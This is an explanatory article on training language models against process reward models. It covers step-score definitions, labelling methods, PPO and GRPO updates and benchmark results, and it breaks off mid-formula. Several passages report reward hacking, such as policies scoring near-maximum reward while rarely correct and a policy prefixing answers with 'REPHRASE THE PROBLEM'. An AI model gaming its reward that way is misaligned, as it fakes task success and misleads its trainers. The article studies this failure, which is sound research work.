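# Training a language model against a process reward model

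## Policies, reasoning steps and reward models

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution, given the question and the steps before it. Reinforcement learning can use these scores to train a second model, the language model that writes the solutions, by adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more common. Most experiments use mathematics problems, because a program can check the answer and a person can check the working. A few use proofs, or agents that call software tools over many turns. A simpler method rewards only the final answer. A PRM costs more to build and makes its own mistakes, but it can locate where a solution went wrong.

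### One question, two solutions

A school buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, hands out 9 pencils, and divides the rest equally among 3 classrooms. How many does each classroom get? The answer is 13. Here are two attempts.

| Step | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 12 = 48 pencils | 4 × 12 = 46 pencils |
| 2 | 48 − 9 = 39 remain | 46 − 9 = 39 remain |
| 3 | 39 ÷ 3 = 12 each | 39 ÷ 3 = 13 each |

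A final-answer check compares the last number with 13, so A gets 0 despite two correct lines, and B gets 1 because its two errors happen to cancel. A step-by-step check marks A's lines as right, right, wrong, and marks B as wrong from the first line. Whether B's last line counts as wrong depends on the labelling convention, since 39 ÷ 3 really is 13. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, labelled a step by whether all the steps so far were correct, which makes B's third line wrong too.

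The *policy* is the model that writes the solutions, viewed as a rule that takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The model writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities. A *step* is a segment of the solution that receives one score, usually a line, a paragraph or a numbered item. A *rollout* is one complete solution sampled from the policy during training, so A and B could be two rollouts for the same question. The *outcome reward* is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. When nobody has the answer, researchers sometimes train an outcome reward model to predict from the text whether the final answer is right, but this can introduce errors that comparison with a known answer, such as 13, avoids.

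The number a PRM gives to one step is the *step score*. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the common form as

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the question, $s_{1:t}$ is the solution up to and including step $t$, $f_\theta$ is a neural network, and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. A good PRM might score solution A at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.08. A more general definition appears in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025): a PRM is any function that cuts a solution into consecutive pieces and attaches a number to each. An outcome reward model is then the trivial case with a single piece. The cutting belongs to the definition because the same text, divided differently, earns different rewards.

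### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A worked solution fits easily into reinforcement learning's framework of states, actions and rewards. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) define the state as the question plus the steps so far, and the action as the next step. Appending that step to the old state gives the new one. For solution A, the first state is the question, the first action is the line "4 × 12 = 48 pencils", and the second state is the question followed by that line. All the randomness comes from the policy, because appending a given step to a given state always produces the same new state.

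Rewards attach to the actions. With an outcome reward, every step earns 0 except the last, which earns the verdict on the answer. With a PRM, every step earns something. The *return* from a step is the total reward from there to the end of the rollout:

$$G_h = r_h + r_{h+1} + \dots + r_H,$$

with $H$ the number of steps. (Textbooks often shrink later rewards by a discount factor; Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, leave it out.) Under the outcome reward all three steps of solution B have a return of 1, the false multiplication included, and all three steps of A have a return of 0. Under the PRM scores above, A's returns are 2.00, 1.03 and 0.08. Adding the scores up is only one way to form a return, and it brings trouble of its own.

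*Credit assignment* means deciding how much each step contributed to success or failure. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) state the usual complaint that outcome rewards give no credit to the correct steps of a partly successful solution, as in A's case.

A raw return is a poor guide to what should change. A return of 1 on a question the policy always answers correctly carries no news. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the return they expected, and work with the difference. That difference is the *advantage*. Setlur and colleagues give the exact version. Let $V(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the expected return after taking action $a$ there. Then

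$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

With an outcome reward, both quantities are chances of reaching the right answer. Suppose the policy solves the pencil question 60% of the time from scratch, 70% of the time after writing A's first line, and 80% of the time after the second. The third line ends the solution with a wrong answer, so the chance drops to 0. The three advantages are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.8. They add up to −0.6, which is the final reward of 0 minus the 0.6 expected at the start. The advantages therefore divide the shortfall among the steps, and only the bad division gets a negative one. In practice these chances are unknown, so an algorithm has to estimate them by sampling many continuations or by training a network to predict them.

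### From advantages to weights

The method that turns advantages into changes in the policy's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) is the *policy gradient*. Its usual estimator, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write it, is

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\hat A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ multiplies this term, so the weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, by an amount that depends on its size. The hat on the expectation means an average over a batch of sampled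 text. The probability of a step is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over its tokens, and an advantage assigned to the step applies to every token in it.

Rewards enter the formula only through $\hat A_t$, so no separate term measures whether a step is true. The gradient passes only through the policy, and the PRM is a black box that returns a number. The policy can therefore learn to exploit a weakness in the PRM only if a rollout happens to exploit it and the update then makes that behavior more common.

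Most of the experiments use PPO or GRPO, two algorithms that differ mainly in the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, called the value network, to predict the remaining reward from the text so far. PPO's advantage estimate is how much the rewards that followed, combined with the network's later predictions, exceed that prediction.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several rollouts for the same question and uses their mean reward as the baseline, so it needs no value network. In the outcome-reward version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

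If four rollouts of the pencil question earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token of the three correct rollouts gets an advantage of +0.58, and every token of the wrong one gets −1.73. If the wrong one is solution A, training discourages its two sound lines as strongly as its bad division. Step scores offer a way to treat the sound lines and the bad division differently.

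Both algorithms also limit how far one batch of data can move the policy. They divide the new probability of an action by the old one and stop rewarding further change once this ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with that band scored 0.82, while updates with no limit scored −0.39.

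Clipping limits each update but not the total change over thousands of updates, so many training runs add a *KL penalty*, a term that penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning*. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, averaged over text the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their probabilities diverge. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 training steps, which allowed its policy to move far from its starting point in stages.

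### Choosing solutions and training the writer

A PRM can improve answers without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions, the PRM scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. This requires a single score per solution, and researchers have used either the product of the step scores or the lowest of them. Solution A scores about 0.07 by the product and 0.08 by the minimum, so one bad line gives it a low score either way. Beam search uses the PRM before the solutions are complete. It keeps a handful of partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, and retains the best-scoring ones. Some of the best-known PRM results come entirely from methods like these. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for example, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) never trained the solution-writing model against their PRM.

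Researchers can use a process reward model (PRM) to train a language model, which changes its weights, or to select among its solutions at test time. In *MATH-SHEPHERD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured both uses on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Training with PPO and a reward at the end of each step raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Adding PRM selection at test time raised accuracy to 89.1% and 43.5%. This takes more computation per question, because selection in these experiments meant generating and scoring 256 solutions, while the trained model alone writes one.

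Ranking solutions and training a policy also place different demands on the process reward model (PRM). To rank an ordinary batch of solutions well, a PRM only has to be accurate on the kind of text an unchanged policy produces. Training keeps shifting that text toward whatever the PRM scores highly, so the PRM has to be accurate on the new text as well.

### Searching for the highest score

If a PRM gives slightly too much credit to lines that restate the question, rollouts with such lines earn above-average reward. The update makes these lines more likely, so the next batch contains more of them and the next update reinforces them again. Training reinforces whatever scores highest, including behaviour that scores well only because the PRM is wrong. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns high reward without doing the intended task. It can be measured as *reward over-optimisation*, in which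 the reward model's score keeps rising while true performance stalls or falls. Outcome rewards are much harder to exploit as long as the answer checker is trustworthy, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, whereas a PRM is a learned model that can be biased or miscalibrated.

The standard measurement of over-optimisation predates PRM training and concerns reward models that score a whole response. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and called it the gold model. They trained smaller "proxy" models on its verdicts, optimised a policy against a proxy, and tracked the gold score throughout. It rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve fitted

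$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. The formula also implies that a policy about 2.7 times as far out as the peak has lost everything it gained. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. A KL penalty did not: in these experiments it acted like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Best-of-N selection showed the same rise and fall, so leaving the weights alone is no complete protection.

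With PRMs, the gap between reward and correctness can be extreme. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies against PRMs on problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition. The policies reached PRM rewards above 0.9, close to the maximum, while fewer than 4% of their answers were correct. Part of the reason is *distribution shift*, a difference between the text the reward model was trained on and the text the policy writes. Pan and colleagues observe that the number of possible partial solutions grows exponentially with length, so the PRM has to score text unlike any in its training set. The mismatch grows as training changes the policy.

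### From 2022 to 2026

Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of process and outcome feedback in 2022, on grade-school word problems. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human step labels. That December Wang and colleagues replaced the human labellers with an automatic procedure and trained policies against the resulting PRM. In 2024 Setlur and colleagues reported that PRMs with automatic labels had beaten outcome reward models by only 1–2%, and proposed redefining what a step score measures. In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* turned much of the field towards outcome rewards. Its developers had avoided PRMs for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. Interest in step scores returned within months. That April, *Stop Summation* (2025) argued that a single reward per response may make training less efficient as responses grow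 longer. In January 2026 Liu and colleagues gave the PRM a narrower task, first-error detection, or finding the earliest wrong step. *VeriGate*, from May, tries to add step scores to GRPO while keeping the reliability of a checked answer. In October, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) applied the method to tool-using agents that edit video, and reward hacking appeared there too. With the PRM's weight held fixed, the process reward kept rising after the thirtieth update while the outcome reward fell.

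## What a step score measures and where its labels come from

Researchers use "step score" for three different quantities: whether the step is correct, how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that step, and how much the step changed that likelihood. Two process reward models (PRMs) can therefore give the same step very different scores without either being wrong.

### Correctness, value and progress

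*Correctness* concerns only the text so far:

$$c_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if steps } 1,\dots,t \text{ contain no error}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A PRM that learns from such labels outputs its estimate of the probability that $c_t = 1$.

*Value* is the chance of reaching the right answer from the current point. It depends on who finishes the solution, so the formula has to name a policy $\mu$:

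$$Q^\mu(s_t,a_t) = \Pr(\text{final answer is right} \mid s_t, a_t,\ \mu \text{ writes the rest}).$$

*Progress* is the change in value that the step brought about:

$$A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = Q^\mu(s_t,a_t) - Q^\mu(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

For the first step, the value subtracted is the chance of success given only the question. Progress is the same as the advantage in the previous section, except that $\mu$ can differ from the policy being trained.

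The three differ on the pencil question. Suppose again that the policy succeeds 60% of the time from scratch, 70% after the correct multiplication, 80% after the correct subtraction, and 20% after a wrong multiplication.

| Line | Correctness | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 12 = 48 pencils", as the opening line | 1 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| "We need the number of pencils per classroom", as the opening line | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
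| The same sentence, after "48 − 9 = 39 remain" | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "4 × 12 = 46 pencils", as the opening line | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

A step that only restates earlier information gets full marks for correctness and none for progress. Its value score depends entirely on where it appears in the solution.

Some definitions mix these quantities. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has. The probability that the whole solution succeeds is then the product of $1-h(t)$ over all steps, and each step's reward is $\log(1-h(t))$. A harmless restatement has $h(t) = 0$, so its reward is $\log 1 = 0$, much as it would be under a progress score.

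Researchers disagree about what a PRM should measure. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who want a PRM to locate errors, argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that it should judge whether the current step is correct, and that a model predicting future success is actually a value model. Setlur and colleagues want step rewards to improve a policy's final answers. They argue that a policy may need to take trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover a solution, so rewarding only correctness can hinder the search.

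### Human labels

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues collected. Labellers read a fine-tuned GPT-4 model's solutions to MATH problems and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also had to move the solution forward. Everything else was negative. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, since a worked solution might have biased them towards one route. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions.

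Under these instructions, labellers judged progress as well as correctness, but the scoring dropped the judgement of progress. When Lightman and colleagues used the PRM to rank solutions, they counted neutral as positive, which did slightly better than counting it as negative (78.2% against 77.4%).

In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. Step labels therefore give the same information as an answer check when a solution is correct, that every step is fine, but they also show where the first mistake is when a solution is wrong. Labelling obvious mistakes does little to improve a PRM, so the team mostly chose solutions with wrong answers that the current PRM had scored highly. They labelled in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. In a smaller simulation, a similar selection strategy was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection.

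Human labels sometimes reflect a step's value as well as its correctness. According to *AutoPRM* (2024), the rule from Uesato and colleagues counts a step as a significant error if its reasoning is wrong, or if nobody could still reach the right answer without revising it, which is a question of value.

Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM by best-of-N selection. They sampled 1,860 solutions for each of 500 held-out MATH problems, multiplied the step scores within each solution, and checked the final answer of the solution with the highest product. That answer was correct on 78.2% of the problems. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding figures as 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting, which picks the most common answer. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions sampled per problem.

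The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which could also have affected their results. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. The reward models trained on step labels did better at every data size. Because the generator was never trained against the PRM, the 78.2% is evidence only about ranking a fixed model's outputs.

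### Labels from sampled completions

Human labelling is expensive, and *Monte Carlo labelling* replaces the reader with repeated sampling. In *MATH-SHEPHERD*, Wang and colleagues cut a solution off after step $t$ and had a language model, the *completer*, finish it $N$ times. They compared the resulting answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$ and computed one of two labels:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

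If one completion in eight succeeds, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1. The soft label estimates the value $Q^\mu$, where $\mu$ is the completer. The hard label is that estimate rounded up to 1 if any completion succeeds, although it looks like a mark of whether the step is correct.

*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* offers a formula that runs between the two. With $r_j = 1$ for a successful completion and 0 for a failure, the label is

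$$y_t = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\eta r_j}\Big).$$

This approaches the soft label as $\eta$ shrinks towards zero and the hard label as $\eta$ grows. For one success in eight, the label is 0.29 at $\eta = 2$ and 0.79 at $\eta = 10$, the settings that Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose for their two completers. They report that best-of-N selection improved by about 1% on GSM8K and 2–3% on MATH over other PRMs.

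To check the accuracy of such labels, Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions per step, the hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, which the team attributed to false positives. If the completer reaches the correct answer from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one completion does so is 34% with four completions and 81% with sixteen. Soft labels came closer to the hand labels as $N$ grew, but PRMs trained on either kind performed about equally well.

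A sound step can also get a 0, because on a hard problem the completer may fail every time it continues from that step. A stronger completer makes this less likely, but it also reaches the correct answer from wrong steps more often.

### Labels from a judging model or a proof checker

A language model can instead read the solution and mark each step, as a human labeller would. It can judge correctness directly, but the PRM then learns the judge's mistakes too. *PRO-Step* (2026) used this method for a question-answering system that alternates between searching, reasoning and answering. The judge's labels agreed with the researchers' own on 84% of the steps in a sample of 50 runs.

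A second audit compared the judge's labels with a frontier model's, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches. It was 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the label depended on whether a passage added "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up a tenth of this audit, so the last figure is rough, but it suggests that a judge's ratings of a step's usefulness are much less reliable than its ratings of an answer.

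For proofs, a program can supply more reliable labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) derives them from Lean, software that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. Tool-using agents have no such checker for most actions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of one action is often unclear and has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. Step scores for agents therefore tend to be values. Implicit PRMs use no step labels and infer step scores from a model trained on whole-solution labels.

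### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a PRM recognises mistakes, using 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three annotators agreed within five attempts, and about 30% did not meet this requirement.

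The task is to locate the first error or report that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count because whether they are labelled correct depends on the labelling convention, as with the last line of solution B. A PRM's prediction is the first step whose score falls below a threshold.

The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{ok}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{ok}}},$$

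where $a_{\text{err}}$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first error, and $a_{\text{ok}}$ is the share of sound solutions that it passes. (This differs from the usual F1, which combines precision and recall.) The harmonic mean punishes a model that approves nearly everything. On the hardest subset, Omni-MATH, a PRM trained on the original *MATH-SHEPHERD* data passed 95% of the sound solutions but located only 4% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.7.

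Zhang and colleagues used this benchmark to compare label sources. They trained one PRM on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels, a second on the same solutions with labels from a judging model, and a third on PRM800K. They also measured best-of-8 performance, averaged over seven test sets.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | First-error F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
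| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three PRMs rank in exactly the opposite order on the two tasks. The one trained on human labels was best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, and worst at choosing answers. The gap in error-finding is large, but the differences in answer selection are small, and plain majority voting beat all three PRMs at selection with 66.2%.

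Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of Monte Carlo labels to what they measure, which is how often a completer reaches the right answer from a given step. A completer can reach the right answer from a wrong step or fail to reach it from a correct one, so its success rate is poor evidence of whether the step is correct. In the *ProcessBench* annotations, 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Monte Carlo labelling counts such solutions as successes.

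This also explains the reversed ranking. Best-of-N selection checks only the final answer, so a strict PRM loses points whenever it rejects a correct answer because the derivation is faulty. Developers who tune a PRM on this test alone can produce something close to an outcome reward model. For four of the open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, more than 40% of solutions received their lowest score on the final step, where the answer normally appears.

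What a step score means also affects how to combine scores. If each score is a value, meaning an estimate of the chance that the solution will succeed, multiplying the scores counts that chance repeatedly, while the last score already covers the whole solution. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the last score worked better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

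The remedy was to keep a solution only when the Monte Carlo labels and the judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After this filtering, hard labels clearly beat soft ones. The best cut-off for hard labels was the most lenient, which marked a step wrong only if all eight completions failed. Both findings make sense if the goal is to measure correctness, since a sound step on a hard problem shouldn't score lower because the completer often fails.

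The resulting models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Earlier open PRMs had scored between 27 and 42. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted to criticise the solutions, scored 87.9. These figures date from the winter of 2024–25 and don't show the best performance today, because general models have improved greatly since. Specialised PRMs have improved more slowly. In a September comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall score, although the paper's method beat it by 4.2% on the MATH subset.

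### Progress under a separate prover

A score that finds errors well isn't necessarily a good training reward. Setlur and colleagues consider what makes a good reward, and their objection to plain value scores begins with beam search. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 can still have a higher value than one that raises it by 0.20, because the first step started from a more promising partial solution. A search that ranks steps by value then keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one.

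They propose adding a progress term to the usual outcome-based signal, which gives each step the effective reward

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\alpha$ is a weight, and $\mu$ is a separate *prover policy*, whose chance of finishing the problem is the measure of progress.

The prover $\mu$ has to be separate from the policy $\pi$ because rewarding the policy's own progress doesn't change the direction of the expected update. The policy gradient already subtracts a baseline from $Q^\pi$, which turns it into the advantage $A^\pi$, so with $\mu = \pi$ the expected update is $(1+\alpha)$ times the update from outcome rewards alone.

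Nor will any other prover do. One that almost always fails gives every step a progress score near zero. One that almost always succeeds does the same, since it recovers from bad steps as easily as it continues from good ones. A convenient family of provers consists of the policy itself with $K$ attempts, where one success is enough:

$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = 1 - \big(1 - Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big)^K.$$

If one candidate step leaves the policy with a 10% chance of success and another leaves it with a 30% chance, the gap between them is 20 percentage points. With four attempts, the chances of at least one success are 34% and 76%, a gap of 42 points. With 32 attempts, they are 97% and almost 100%, a gap of 3 points. In the search experiments, four attempts worked best.

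Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. With $\alpha = 1$ and learning rate $\gamma$, and up to constant factors, the improvement is at least

$$\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big].$$

The variance is large when the prover's advantage differs widely between the steps the policy might write. The product of the two advantages turns negative when steps that help the prover hurt the policy. The bound does not require the prover to be stronger than the policy, and in the experiments a 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter policy more than a 27-billion-parameter prover did.

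The team tested the idea on MATH with Gemma, a family of open models from Google. Beam search with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, adding progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and reached a given accuracy with one-fifth to one-sixth as many samples. The trained 2-billion-parameter policy also had a higher pass@N (the chance that at least one of N sampled solutions is right), which suggests that it explored more varied approaches.

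These gains are large, but they come from one family of models and one set of problems. The team used validation data to choose $\alpha$, setting it to 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. They kept the PRM fixed throughout training, even though the policy surpassed the provers within a few updates. They leave open how to choose good provers as the policy changes.

Progress scores also depend on Monte Carlo estimates, and subtracting one estimate from another increases the noise. Setlur and colleagues drew 20 completions for each partial solution. At a true success rate of 50%, such an estimate has a standard deviation of 0.11. The difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.16, which is larger than the 0.1 gain from a good step in the pencil example. A PRM trained on over 300,000 partial solutions can average out much of this noise, but its remaining errors limit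 how well the method can work.

### What each score encourages

A correctness score gives full marks to any true sentence. A policy rewarded for each correct step can therefore earn reward by restating the question, defining symbols and repeating arithmetic it has already done, while attempting the hard part of the problem risks a low score. Lightman and colleagues saw this problem even without optimising a policy against the scores. In an early phase of their project, labellers rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a randomly selected positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". The first-error task doesn't detect this weakness, because a step that adds nothing is not an error. PRMBench, another benchmark described in *Sailing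 by the Stars* (2025), also grades PRMs on simplicity.

A value score rewards a step for where the solution stands after it, even if the step made no progress. The restatement after "39 remain" scores 0.8 entirely because of the lines before it. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's value instead of its progress, the policy in several runs learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The line earned a positive reward because the prover could still solve the problem after it, and the policy never stopped using it.

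Value and progress differ by the same amount for every step available at a given point, so an algorithm that could compare all those steps at once would make the same updates with either score. A real algorithm sees only a few samples, so if it uses value instead of progress, the part of the score that the step didn't contribute adds noise to the update.

A progress score gives the same line roughly zero. Over a whole solution, exact progress scores add up to the final chance of success minus the initial one, so idle lines cannot raise the total. But a trained PRM only estimates progress, and a policy can still raise its score by writing the kinds of lines whose progress the PRM overestimates.

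## How step scores become an update to the policy

The training algorithm converts each step score into an advantage for every token in the step, then uses those advantages to update the policy. Algorithms use different formulas for this conversion, so the same scores can make a sound step more likely under one formula and less likely under another.

### One training iteration

In each iteration, the current policy first samples several rollouts for each question in a batch. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes a run with 64 rollouts per question and about 144,000 questions, so one pass through the questions would take about 9.2 million rollouts. The *VeriGate* runs used 8 per question. Sampling is slow because the policy generates each rollout one token at a time.

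A program then cuts each rollout into steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, list the usual methods: rules that detect boundaries, strict output formats (such as numbered markers like "Step 1:"), and special tokens. In the *VeriGate* runs, a blank line ended a step. Cutting takes almost no compute, but bad cuts make the credit each step receives less precise. A line break may not coincide with a logical decision, a problem that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, call resolution mismatch. They group text with similar scores into chunks and give everything in a chunk the same credit. Tool-using agents have more natural boundaries, since each interaction with a tool can count as one step.

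Next, the PRM typically reads the question and the rollout, with a marker after each step, and outputs a score at every marker. Each score depends only on the text before its marker, so one pass over the rollout yields all the scores. This is much faster than generating the rollout, but the PRM takes up GPU memory, which limits the batch size and slows training, according to *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025). By Lambert's count, PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the value network. GRPO drops the value network, which saves a lot of memory because that network is usually about as big as the policy and is also being trained. The weights of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 gigabytes, and a model in training needs several times that.

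Some of the compute goes into labelling the PRM's training data, before the first iteration. *MATH-SHEPHERD* labelled about 440,000 solutions by sampling eight completions per step. At six steps per solution, that would be about 21 million completions.

The program places each score on the last token of its step and gives every other token a reward of zero. All the tokens in a step therefore have the same return, which includes that step's score. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline from this return.

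The update then changes the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\min\Big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})},$$

where $o$ is the rollout, $|o|$ its length in tokens, $q$ the question, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the version of the policy that wrote the rollout. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$ gives the usual clipping band of 0.8 to 1.2.

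Clipping matters only when the algorithm makes several updates from the same rollouts. The *DeepSeekMath* run made one update per batch, so the new and old policies were identical when each update was computed, and every ratio was 1. Clipping therefore had no effect, and the KL penalty was the only term limiting how far the policy moved.

That penalty comes in two forms. PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at each token:

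$$r_t - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}.$$

GRPO leaves the rewards alone and subtracts a separate term from the objective:

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right).$$

Both expressions average out to the KL divergence times $\beta$, but they penalize individual tokens differently. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in both the *MATH-SHEPHERD* and *DeepSeekMath* runs, PPO's form gives a penalty of 0.028. Thirty such tokens add up to a penalty of 0.83, nearly as large as the reward for a good step. If the two probabilities are swapped, PPO's form gives a bonus of 0.028, whereas GRPO's form, which is never negative, still gives a penalty of 0.012.

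The updated policy then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Nothing in this cycle checks whether the scores are correct, and *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong even in the human-labelled PRM800K.

### Step scores in PPO

Gao, Xu and colleagues write the objective for PPO with step scores as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\sum_{k} r(q,p^{(k)}) + \text{Correct}(q,s) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid q)}\right].$$

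Here $p^{(k)}$ is the solution up to step $k$, $r$ is its step score, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the step scores, and $\text{Correct}$ is 1 if the finished solution $s$ has the right answer. Some runs leave out the answer term and train on step scores alone.

To turn these rewards into advantages, PPO uses a method called generalised advantage estimation. Written for steps instead of tokens, and without a discount factor, it is

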